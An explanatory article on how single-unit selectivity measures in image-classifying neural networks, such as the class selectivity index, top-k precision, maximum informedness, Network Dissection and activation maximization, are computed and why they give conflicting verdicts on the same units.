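# Selectivity metrics for single units in neural networks and how they mislead

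## What it means for a unit to be selective

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "school bus", by passing numbers through layers of simple elements called units. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. A unit is selective to the extent that its activation separates one class of inputs from all the others. A unit with high activations for photographs of buses and low activations for everything else would be highly selective for buses, and most researchers would be tempted to call it a bus detector.

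A network can have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell how it works by reading them directly. If single units stood for recognizable things, researchers could at least list those things. They have therefore devised several scores for how selective a unit is, but these scores often give contradictory results for the same unit.

### Units, layers and activations

A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and adds a constant. In most image networks, the unit then rectifies the sum by replacing a negative value with zero and leaving a positive one unchanged, so the activation is max(0, sum). Every input with a negative sum therefore gets the same activation, however negative the sum is, which is why measurements of units contain so many exact zeros. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) report in *Are there any 'object detectors'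 in the hidden layers of CNNs* that one unit had an activation of zero for 596,734 of 721,536 photographs, or 83%.

In a fully connected layer, each unit receives the activations of all the units in the previous layer. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers instead, where a unit is a filter. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at many positions across the image, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. This produces a map of numbers, one per position. To treat the filter as a single unit, researchers reduce the map to one number, usually its maximum or mean.

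The last layer of a classifier, called the output layer, has one unit per class. The training target is one-hot, meaning 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, so training forces output units to be selective. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. No training target specifies what any one of their units should respond to, so a bus detector in a hidden layer would be a discovery about what networks learn.

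Most of the measurements in this literature come from AlexNet, an image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories of objects and animals. AlexNet is tiny by current standards, with 8 layers and 60 million parameters (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). Five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) feed three fully connected ones (fc6 to fc8). The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, and conv5 has 256 filters. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each, and fc8, the output layer, has 1,000. The name fc6.1199 means unit number 1199 in layer fc6.

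### Tuning and the grandmother cell

Studying units one at a time comes from neuroscience. Physiologists recorded from a single neuron, presented many stimuli and noted which ones made it fire most. The way a neuron's response varies across stimuli is its tuning, and the stimulus with the largest response is its preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 recordings showed that simple cells in the visual cortex prefer edges at a particular location. Barrett and colleagues recount that neurons further along the visual pathway prefer more complex things, up to "concept cells" tuned to one object more or less regardless of how it looks in the picture. Image classifiers show a similar progression from edges through textures to whole objects.

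According to the same review, neuroscientists concentrated on cleanly tuned neurons partly because their equipment allowed little else, and later studies found that such neurons were relatively uncommon. Neurons with ambiguous tuning often carried much information about the task, especially when researchers analysed many of them together.

A set of units can represent a set of things in two ways. In a localist code, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed code, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), describe the first relationship as one-to-one and the second as many-to-many, and they add that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a specified set of things. Their example is a 1981 model of reading with a layer of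 letter units below a layer of word units. The input "time" activates four letter units, each of which is also active for many other words, so the letter layer is localist relative to letters but distributed relative to words.

The extreme case of a localist code is the grandmother cell, a neuron that represents one's grandmother and nothing else. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the name to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a surgeon who removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. The term spread without an agreed meaning, and writers used it both for a cell that represents one particular grandmother and for a cell that represents grandmothers in general.

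By the 2000s most neuroscientists had rejected the idea. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in 2009 that they had done so too early. Physiologists kept finding neurons that responded very selectively to familiar faces and objects, and he thought localist theories explained these findings better than distributed ones. Two replies to his argument followed in 2010.

Plaut and McClelland questioned the evidence from a study that recorded from 850 neurons while showing 27 faces, and found a single neuron that responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. That neuron might also have responded to faces that weren't shown, or to some feature that only one face in that small set had. Proving that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on all possible things. They also doubted that "one thing" had a clear meaning. Bowers could recognize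 his breakfast toast on a given morning although he had never seen that piece of toast before, so a localist unit would have to stand for a class, such as toast. But there are many kinds of bread and many ways of toasting it. However many units a localist adds, some unit will respond the same way to things whose differences matter in some context.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argued that the line between distributed, localist and grandmother-cell coding is hard to draw with real data, and they placed all three on one continuum. They preferred to measure sparseness, which is roughly how small a share of stimuli a neuron responds to. They suspected that the brain uses distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones higher up.

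Bowers thinks his critics refuted a theory that nobody held. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he says the grandmother cell hypothesis covers only familiar categories. On his account, a person needs a unit for tulips, but needs a unit for one particular tulip only if they can tell it from the others. The tulip unit may respond weakly to similar flowers, and the person identifies a tulip when the unit's activation passes some threshold. In *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) still called the rejection of the hypothesis premature.

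This reply handles the toast example fairly well, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem, because no physiologist can show a neuron everything. That problem is much smaller in an artificial network, where a researcher can present every training image and record every unit's activation. The researcher can also test the threshold idea by looking for an activation level that all the members of a class exceed and nothing else does. But the test still requires a list of categories. In ImageNet the 1,000 categories serve as that list, and a unit that responded perfectly to some striped wing pattern would be scored as a mediocre detector of any one butterfly species.

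### Reading a jitterplot

A jitterplot shows a single unit's activations across a dataset. Each point is one input, and its horizontal position is the unit's activation for that input. Its vertical position is random, so that the points do not all land on one line. Colours or symbols mark the class of interest.

For a localist unit, a vertical line can separate all the points of one class, on the right, from every other point. Gale and colleagues reprint such a plot for a unit in a small recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step), where the class was words containing the letter "j". For an unselective unit, the points of the class are scattered among the rest.

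Most of the interesting units fall somewhere in between. One example is fc6.1199, an AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues plotted with Monarch butterflies marked. Monarchs account for 59 of its 60 highest activations, but they also appear throughout the rest of the range. Their average activation is about 39, against a maximum of 95, and 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs have an activation of exactly zero. The highest activations alone would suggest that the unit is a Monarch detector, but its responses to the full set of Monarch photographs cast doubt on that.

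Crowding in a jitterplot is hard to judge by eye. For this unit, more than four fifths of the photographs fall in the thin strip of zeros at the left edge.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To use a unit as a detector, one picks a threshold and treats every activation above it as a "yes". A class member is a hit if its activation is above the threshold and a miss if it is below. A non-member is a false alarm if its activation is above the threshold and a correct rejection if it is below. The table gives the counts for fc6.1199 at a threshold that only the 60 strongest activations exceed. The counts cover the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, the only ones for which Gale and colleagues recorded activations.

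| | Above threshold | Below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterflies | 59 (hits) | 1,182 (misses) | 1,241 |
| All other photographs | 1 (false alarm) | 720,294 (correct rejections) | 720,295 |
| Total | 60 | 721,476 | 721,536 |

Four ratios follow from these counts.

- Recall is the share of members above the threshold: 59 of 1,241, or 4.8%.
- Specificity is the share of non-members below the threshold, here 99.9999%. The remainder is the false-alarm rate.
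- Precision is the share of the inputs above the threshold that are members: 59 of 60, or 98%. The remainder, 1 in 60, is the false discovery proportion.
- Prevalence is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to the class: 1,241 of 721,536, or 0.17%. It does not depend on the unit at all.

The false-alarm rate and the false discovery proportion are easy to mix up because both count the same false alarms. The false-alarm rate divides that count by the number of non-members, while the false discovery proportion divides it by the number of all items above the threshold. In this example they differ by a factor of about 12,000. Papers do not always distinguish them. The "false alarm rate of .02" that Gale and colleagues report for this threshold is the false discovery proportion.

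If the threshold drops to just above zero, all but 72 of the Monarchs pass, so recall rises to 94%. But roughly 120,000 other photographs also pass, and precision falls to about 1%. Precision is this low even though the false-alarm rate is only about 17%, because non-Monarchs outnumber Monarchs by 580 to 1. Even a detector that caught every Monarch with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce some 7,200 false alarms along with its 1,241 hits.

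The unit's activation is still clearly related to Monarchs. They make up 0.17% of all the photographs, and their share is five or six times higher among the photographs selected by even the generous threshold. Whether the unit should be called a "detector" depends on which of the ratios one cares about and where one sets the threshold.

### Four groups and four measures

Between 2014 and 2018 four groups published conclusions about single-unit selectivity, each with its own measure. Gale and colleagues summarize them as follows.

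Bowers and colleagues (2014) looked for strictly localist units and reported many that were selective for particular letters or words in recurrent networks that had to hold several words in memory at once. Zhou and colleagues (2015) examined the images that activated each unit most strongly and concluded that image classifiers learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) synthesized images to activate hidden units as strongly as possible and found some of the images recognizable, including one that looked like a lighthouse. Morcos and colleagues (2018) compared units' average activations across classes, found many highly selective units, and concluded that these units were not especially important to the networks' performance.

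These conclusions conflict. Zhou's group thought the detectors were important for identifying objects, while Morcos's group warned that methods that focus on highly selective units may mislead. Bowers's group found no localist units in networks that learned items one at a time, but two of the other groups saw signs of object-selective units in image classifiers, which also handle one image at a time.

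The four groups trained different architectures on different tasks, so their networks may really have differed, and some disagreement was to be expected. But the groups also defined "selective" differently, and a unit like fc6.1199 can pass one group's test easily while failing another's. Readers could not separate these explanations using the published results, because the network, the task and the measure all changed at once. Gale and colleagues, whose team included Bowers and so was not neutral, tried to separate them by applying all the measures to the same units.

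## What each measure computes

Researchers usually call a unit selective for a category if it responds more to that category than to others. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, a comparison of brains with artificial networks, describes this definition as underconstrained. "Responds more" could refer to the unit's average response, its few strongest responses, or its response to every member of the category, and the measures differ mainly in which of these they quantify.

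Suppose a researcher shows a network twenty photographs, four each of buses, trucks, trams, dogs and lakes, and sorts them by one unit's activation.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | bus | bus | truck | bus | truck | tram | bus | all the rest |
| Activation | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Localist selectivity, top-class selectivity, top-k precision and maximum informedness depend only on how a unit's activations rank the photographs, so stretching the activation scale doesn't change them. The class selectivity index also depends on the activation values. Network Dissection compares positions inside each photograph, and activation maximization doesn't use the ranking.

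### An unbroken run at the top

Localist selectivity, the strictest measure, goes back to Bowers and colleagues' work on recurrent networks in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). If words share units, the patterns for two words held in memory together can merge into an ambiguous blend, a problem they call the superposition catastrophe. They cared about complete separation because a unit that represents only one word avoids this problem.

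A unit is localist for a class if

lowest activation for any member > highest activation for any non-member.

In the example, the lowest activation for a bus is 2 and the highest for a non-bus is 7, so the unit is not localist for buses. The test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires no cutoff. The answer depends on only two photographs, the class member with the lowest activation and the non-member with the highest, so one mislabelled photograph can reverse it.

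That makes the measure useless for ranking units that fall short. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, therefore added a graded version, top-class selectivity. They read down the ranking from the top and count photographs until the first one from a different class. Then they divide the count by the number of photographs in the class:

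top-class selectivity = members above the strongest non-member / all members.

Two of the four buses come before the first truck, so the example scores 50%. A score of 100% means the unit is localist. The score can't reach zero, because the measure uses the class of the top photograph, so at least one photograph always counts. For a class of 1,241 photographs of Monarch butterflies, the minimum is 1 in 1,241, or 0.08%.

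A single non-member near the top of the ranking can greatly lower this score too. Gale and colleagues (2020) renamed the measure "recall with perfect precision" and also computed a relaxed version, recall with 95% precision. In this version, the threshold can move down the ranking as long as non-members make up no more than 5% of the photographs above it, such as one in the first twenty. The relaxation doesn't raise the made-up unit's score, because the first truck already makes up a third of the top three photographs.

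Neither paper sets a minimum score for a unit to count as selective. But Gale and colleagues write that 8% recall at perfect precision, the best they found in AlexNet's hidden layers, is too low to call a unit an "object detector".

### The top 60 photographs

Top-k precision takes a fixed number of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly and measures the share that fit one concept. It comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014, presented at a conference in 2015). They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained to recognize ImageNet's objects and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They wanted to know whether the scene network had learned to recognize objects without being given object labels.

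They first found the part of each photograph that drove the unit. To do this, they covered one patch of 11 by 11 pixels at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the activation changed. They averaged the resulting maps of changes over the unit's top photographs to estimate the size of the region the unit responds to, then used that estimate to cut out the relevant segments.

They then showed the 60 segmented images with the highest activations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Three images with strongly negative scores served as an attention check, and workers could not submit their answers without marking them as misfits. The precision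 of the unit is the share of images that fit the theme:

top-k precision = images that fit the theme / k.

With k = 4, the made-up unit has three buses in its top four and scores 75%. It would narrowly fail, because Zhou and colleagues required a score above 75%. About 60% of the units in each layer of their networks passed.

The original paper used the cutoff to choose which units to include when counting themes by type, so a unit for "blue" or "vertical lines" could meet it as easily as a unit for lamps. Gale and colleagues describe the cutoff as the definition of an object detector, which is a slightly stronger use.

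They also replaced the raters with ImageNet's output classes. For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations (100 in the 2019 paper, 60 in the 2020 one) and found the largest share that belonged to a single class. They call this an approximation of the original method. It is practical to run on thousands of units and removes disagreement between raters, but it changes the test. A rater picks the theme after seeing the pictures, at whatever level of generality fits them best. ImageNet has classes for dog breeds but none for dogs in general, so a unit that responded to all dogs could score near 100% with raters and very low with output classes. Such a unit is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for dogs among the 256 in the last convolutional stage of their ImageNet network. The raters also judged a segment of each image, whereas a class label covers the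 whole photograph. A unit that responded to the leaves behind butterflies would therefore be scored as selective for butterflies.

With either method the score depends on a tiny part of the data. For Gale's group, 60 photographs are about one in 12,000.

### Average activation per class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, modelled their measure on selectivity indices that neuroscientists have used since the 1980s. They average the unit's activation over all the test images of each class and find the class with the highest average. Then they compute

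class selectivity index = (highest class mean − mean for the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean for the other classes).

A convolutional filter's activation map is first averaged over all positions, so a strong response in one corner of the image counts for less than a moderate response everywhere.

The index is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class and 1 if it is active for one class only. An index of 0.5 means the preferred class has three times the average of the rest, and an index of 0.9 means nineteen times. In the example, the buses average 6 and the other sixteen photographs average 0.875, so the index is 5.125 / 6.875, or about 0.75. The upper limit of 1 holds only when the averages can't be negative, as in a layer that rectifies its output. Gale and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that the index can exceed 1 when the average for the other classes is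 below zero.

The index uses every photograph but reduces the activations to two averages, so you cannot tell from the result how many members of the class activate the unit or how much the activations for different classes overlap.

Morcos and colleagues also acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, even though the information may add up to a lot. For example, if a unit's average activation rose in small steps from one class to the next, its activation would improve a guess about the class of any image, but no class would stand far above the rest. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and found qualitatively similar results. They did not examine selectivity for features other than classes. They mainly used the index as a graded score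 to compare with the damage from silencing a unit, so they did not need a threshold for calling a unit selective.

Gale's group call the index CCMAS, for class-conditional mean activity selectivity. They also computed it for the class with the second-highest mean. If a high index meant that a unit was devoted to one class, the second score should be much lower than the first.

### Every threshold in turn

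Maximum informedness takes account of the whole ranking. Gale and colleagues took the formula from a 2011 paper by Powers:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1.

Since specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, this equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0 when members and non-members exceed the threshold equally often, 1 when every member exceeds it and no non-member does, and negative when members exceed it less often than non-members. The researcher computes it for every class at every threshold and keeps the highest value. That value can't fall below 0, because a threshold lower than every activation gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0. A value of 1 means the unit is localist.

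For buses in the example, a threshold just below 5 gives a recall of 3/4 and a specificity of 15/16, so informedness is 0.69. Lowering the threshold to just below 2 adds the last bus, another truck and a tram. This raises recall to 1 and reduces specificity to 13/16, giving the maximum informedness of 0.81.

Informedness does not depend on prevalence, because recall is a share of the members and specificity is a share of the non-members. This makes it convenient for comparing a common class with a rare one. However, the threshold that maximizes informedness can produce far more false alarms than hits, as the generous Monarch threshold did.

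For this reason Gale and colleagues also report recall, specificity and the "false alarm rate" at the chosen threshold. Their "false alarm rate" is again the false discovery proportion. They give a value above 99% for a unit with an informedness of 0.91, whose actual false-alarm rate cannot exceed 9%.

They set no minimum informedness for a detector, but suggest that a unit might reasonably be called one if, at some threshold, it gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that recall and precision both exceed 50%. The made-up unit meets this standard at a threshold just below 5, with three hits, one miss and one false alarm. They regard the choice of standard as a matter of terminology, and a stricter reader could reserve the term for localist units.

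The measures also differ in which class they use. Top-class selectivity uses the class of the top photograph, and top-k precision uses the most common class among the top k. The class selectivity index uses the class with the highest mean, and maximum informedness uses the class with the best separation. All four use the same class in the bus example, but two scores for the same unit may refer to different classes.

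### Overlap inside the picture

A class label such as "bus" applies to a whole photograph, even if the bus fills only a corner of it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores units by whether they respond in the part of the image where a concept appears. The paper introduced Broden, a dataset of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels. The method needs an activation map, so it applies to convolutional filters and not to the units of a fully connected layer.

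1. Run every picture through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Find the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the picture, filling in values by interpolation, and mark every pixel at or above that level.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that have both the mark and the concept's label. Divide by the number of pixels that have at least one of the two.

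The result is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels with the mark and the label / pixels with the mark or the label.

Both counts are totals over the pictures in the dataset that have at least one label of the same type as the concept. For a texture, for example, pictures with no texture labels are excluded. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If a filter exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they report only the highest-scoring one.

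A cutoff of 0.04 is low. If the marks and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. The cutoff is low partly because step 2 limits the marks to roughly 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covered 5% of the pixels, even perfectly placed marks would score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors in all networks but not the networks' ranking. This supports using the count to compare networks, which was a large part of their purpose, but it does not show that a filter with an IoU of 0.05 detects its concept in any everyday sense.

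They also checked the labels against human judgement. Raters saw 15 images for each filter of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among filters that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in conv5 and 91% of the labels written by people. In conv1 they accepted 37% and 82%. Some of the gap comes from the label vocabulary. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a fuller account of the method, that a filter that responds perfectly to something missing from Broden will score badly. Other disagreements are differences in description. For example, the method labelled one filter "crosswalk" and a person labelled it "horizontal lines".

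The strongest evidence that the score reflects something about single units is an experiment in which Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So even at this lenient cutoff, the units match far more concepts than random mixtures do. Earlier work, by contrast, had found random combinations of units to be as interpretable as the units themselves.

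### Synthesizing a preferred input

The methods so far all depend on which images the researcher has. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that the collection may lack the images that would reveal most about the unit. A strong response can also be ambiguous, since a unit that responds to a bird on a branch may be responding to the branch. The alternative is to synthesize an image that activates the unit strongly. *DORA* (2022) calls searching real examples "data-aware" and synthesis "data-agnostic".

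Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this second approach in 2009 under the name activation maximization. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the goal is to solve

maximize a(x) over all images x.

The standard method is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random noise and computes, for every pixel, how a small change would affect the activation. It then shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it and repeats:

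new x = x + step size × gradient of a(x).

Activation maximization uses the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the method this way. The search stops when the activation is high enough or after a set number of steps. It usually finds a local peak, so a different image might activate the unit more strongly.

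Without further constraints, the resulting image tends to look like noise. An image for AlexNet has 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the search can adjust about 155,000 numbers separately. Very few combinations of these numbers look like photographs, and the objective doesn't favour those few. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a fine-grained pattern. If the search starts from a real photograph, it can produce an adversarial example, such as an image that still looks like a school bus but that a network labels "ostrich".

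The remedy is a prior, meaning some preference for images that look natural. The simplest priors subtract a penalty R(x) from the objective:

maximize a(x) − R(x).

A method might heavily penalize extreme pixel values or abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Other methods blur the image at each step, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns that survive the movement build up. These methods improve the local texture but not the overall composition. An image for "bell pepper" may show several shiny green fragments scattered about, with no whole pepper.

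A generator network is a much stronger prior. It takes a code, a list of 4,096 numbers, and turns it into an image. Researchers train it to reconstruct photographs from their fc6 activations in AlexNet, with an extra penalty when a second network can tell its images from real ones. They then search for the code whose image most activates the unit, and leave the pixels to the generator. If G(h) is the image that the generator draws from the code h, the problem becomes

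maximize a(G(h)) − R(h) over all codes h.

A small change in the code alters the whole image in a coordinated way, and the search can reach only images the generator can produce.

The first version of this method produced realistic images with little variety. Whatever the starting point, the results for a unit looked much alike, and they resembled the real photographs that activated it most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this with a step made of three parts:

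new h = h + ε₁ × (realism) + ε₂ × (activation) + ε₃ × (noise).

The method computes the realism part by turning the code into an image and the image back into a code. This round trip tends to return a more typical code, so the difference between the new code and the old one gives the direction to move in. The activation part is the gradient described earlier, and the random noise is meant to encourage variety. Gale and colleagues used this method with its default settings to make 100 images per unit. Each image took 200 steps, with multipliers of 0.00001 for realism, 1 for activation and 10⁻¹⁷ for noise, which makes the noise negligible. Nguyen and colleagues found that the images were diverse anyway, and most of that diversity seems to come from the realism part.

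Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that, with a strong prior, it may be unclear whether a feature in the image comes from the unit or from the prior. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs tends to produce images that look like them. They found that their generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images, which is some reassurance but doesn't show whether a feature in a particular picture came from the unit or the prior.

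Even with an ideal prior, the basic objective has little to do with selectivity, because it rewards a high activation in one unit without limiting the others. According to the survey, an image made for the "hartebeest" output is likely to also activate the "impala" output strongly, because the two antelopes look similar. A variant that rewards the unit's activation relative to the rest of its layer makes the image more specific to that unit, but it still doesn't test how the unit responds to a range of other images.

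Activation maximization produces a picture rather than a score. The calculation uses no class labels, so the final activation value doesn't show which classes the unit separates. The picture counts as evidence of selectivity only if someone looks at it and names what it shows.

A single well-chosen image can make a unit seem easier to name than it is. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images for a conv5 unit that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. They got many kinds of human faces, but also dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. Expectations for the technique have grown nevertheless. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes the hope expressed in the 2009 paper that such images would help researchers understand "the nature of the functions learned by the network". By 2018 Olah and colleagues were pairing neurons with synthesized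 images to show what each one detects.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Question answered | Data used | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Does every member of a class activate the unit more than every non-member? | The weakest member and the strongest non-member | All degrees of selectivity short of perfect |
| Top-class selectivity | What share of the class comes before the first intruder? | The ranking down to the first non-member | Members ranked below the first intruder, however high they are |
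| Recall at 95% precision | What share of the class can a threshold capture if at most 5% of the images above it are non-members? | The ranking down to that threshold | Members below the threshold |
| Top-k precision, human raters | How many of the top k images fit one theme? | Segments of the top k images, usually 60 | All other images, including most of the class |
| Top-k precision, output classes | How many of the top k images belong to one class? | Labels of the top 60 or 100 images | All other images, and any theme broader or narrower than a class |
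| Class selectivity index | How far is the highest class mean above the mean for the rest? | Two averages over the whole test set | Spread and overlap within the averages, and information about several classes at once |
| Maximum informedness | How well can the best single threshold separate a class from the rest? | The whole ranking, for every class | Prevalence, and therefore precision |
| Network Dissection (IoU) | Do the filter's strongest responses fall on the pixels of a concept? | The top 0.5% of activations by position, and pixel labels | Concepts missing from the dataset, and weaker responses |
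| Activation maximization | What kind of image drives the unit hardest? | The network's weights and usually a prior, with no labelled images | Responses to everything else, and any part of the image that comes from the prior |

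## Why the measures disagree on constructed units

Nobody knows in advance what a real unit's selectivity score should be. With a constructed unit, the researcher chooses every activation, so any disagreement between the measures must come from their formulas. Gale and colleagues (2019) constructed three units to expose problems with the class selectivity index. The unattributed calculations below are original and follow directly from the definitions.

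### Four artificial units

The dataset has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. The one-image unit is active for only one image. The ideal unit is strongly active for all 100 images in one class and silent for the rest. The raised unit is active for every image, but its activation is 0.1 higher for one class than for the others. The intruder unit behaves like the ideal unit, except that one image from another class activates it slightly more than any image from the unit's own class does. The intruder row and the informedness column in the table are additions to Gale's figures.

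| Unit | Class selectivity index | Top-100 precision | Top-class selectivity | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-image | 1 | 11% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Ideal | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Raised | 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Intruder | 0.998 | 99% | 1% | 0.999 |

The one-image unit gets a perfect index because its mean for the other nine classes is exactly zero. If its mean for the preferred class is m, the index is (m − 0) / (m + 0), which is 1 however small m is. Its precision of 11% is close to what a unit unrelated to any class would get. The unit is active for only one image, so the other 99 of the top 100 places go to images tied at zero. If those images are drawn at random, about ten of them belong to the preferred class.

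Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe a similar unit that responds to ten cat images and nothing else, and has an index of 1 but a precision of 0.11. They also trained networks with a bonus for a high index. In one network, when the bonus was large, the index and the precision no longer moved together consistently, and more units were silent for at least half the images. They suspected that training had raised the index simply by making units respond to fewer images.

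The raised unit has the opposite problem. Means of about 0.9 and 0.8 would produce its index, since 0.1 / 1.7 is 0.06. But a threshold of 0.85 separates the class perfectly, so every measure based on ranking gives the unit the maximum score. Both results are defensible, because the index measures how much more the unit responds to the class, while the ranking measures show how reliably it does so. A unit in the next layer could subtract 0.8 and multiply by ten to get a perfect detector. But few physiologists would describe a neuron as specific to one class if it fired almost as much for everything else.

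### Units that respond to many classes

The one-image unit is an extreme case, and a critic could dismiss it as a curiosity. A more realistic worry is a unit that responds equally to several classes. Suppose there are C classes of equal size, and a unit has the same activation a for every image in k of them and zero for the rest. The k classes tie for the highest mean, so any of them can serve as the preferred class. Its mean is a. Among the other C − 1 classes, k − 1 also have a mean of a, so

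mean for the other classes = a(k − 1) / (C − 1).

Putting both means into the index, cancelling a and multiplying through by C − 1 gives

class selectivity index = (C − k) / (C − 2 + k).

Maximum informedness is just as easy to find. A threshold between zero and a catches every member of the preferred class, so recall is 1. The false-alarm rate is (k − 1) / (C − 1), and therefore

maximum informedness = (C − k) / (C − 1).

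The table gives both scores for 1,000 classes. The last column, 1/k, is the preferred class's share of the unit's total activation over all images. It also equals the precision at that threshold.

| Classes that activate the unit | Class selectivity index | Maximum informedness | Preferred class's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 10% |
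| 53 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

A unit can respond identically to 53 classes and still have an index of 0.9. Maximum informedness is even more lenient, so it needs to be reported with the precision. Both scores are high because the unit is inactive for most classes. They are reasonable measures of this sparseness, but a reader who sees "0.98 for Monarch butterflies" will probably assume that the unit responds to Monarchs in particular.

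The problem shows up in the index for the second-best class, which Gale's group also computed. This second score equals the first for a unit that responds equally to ten classes, but it is −1 for a unit that responds to only one class, because every other class has a mean of zero.

The same point holds when the other classes have weak responses instead of a mix of full responses and silence. An index s corresponds to a ratio of means

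r = (1 + s) / (1 − s),

which is 19 for an index of 0.9. But with 1,000 equal classes there are 999 others, and the preferred class supplies only

r / (r + C − 1) = 19 / (19 + 999) = 1.9%

of the summed activation. It would need an index of 0.998 to supply half.

With ten classes, an index of 0.9 corresponds to 19/28 of the summed activation, or 68%, and a unit that responds equally to two of the ten scores only 0.80. An index from a ten-class dataset therefore can't be compared directly with one from ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues worked with both kinds of dataset.

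The index can also give very different units the same score. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for every image in the first class, 2 for the second, and so on up to 1,000. Its highest class mean is 1,000 and the mean for the other classes is 500, so its index is 0.33. A unit that responds equally to 500 of the 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest has the same index. The first unit's activation identifies the class of every image, which provides about 10 bits of information, while the second unit's activation only narrows the class down to half of the list, which provides 1 bit. This is an extreme form of the limitation that Morcos and colleagues acknowledged.

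### Moving the zero point

Adding a constant c to every activation leaves the difference between the two means unchanged but adds 2c to their sum:

new index = (difference between the means) / (sum of the means + 2c).

The raised unit has a mean of 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for the other classes. Subtracting 0.7 from every activation raises the index from 0.06 to 0.33, and subtracting 0.8 raises it to 1. Subtracting 0.82 makes the mean for the other classes negative and gives an index of 1.67. If 0.85 is subtracted, the means sum to zero and the index is undefined. Subtracting 0.9 gives −1. The measures based on ranking stay the same because none of these subtractions changes the order of the images.

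In a fully connected network, such a shift need not change the output, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its biases. The index's zero point does have some justification in a rectified layer, where a unit at zero contributes nothing to the next layer. Problems with the index arise when activations can be negative.

Leavitt and Morcos had to handle negative activations from "leaky" units, which shrink negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. They subtracted each unit's lowest activation before computing the index. This keeps the index between 0 and 1, but it means a single image can set the zero point. If the two means are 2 and 0 and the lowest activation is −1, the shifted means are 3 and 1 and the index is 0.5. If one odd image in a large dataset has an activation of −4, the shifted means become about 6 and 4, and the index falls to about 0.2.

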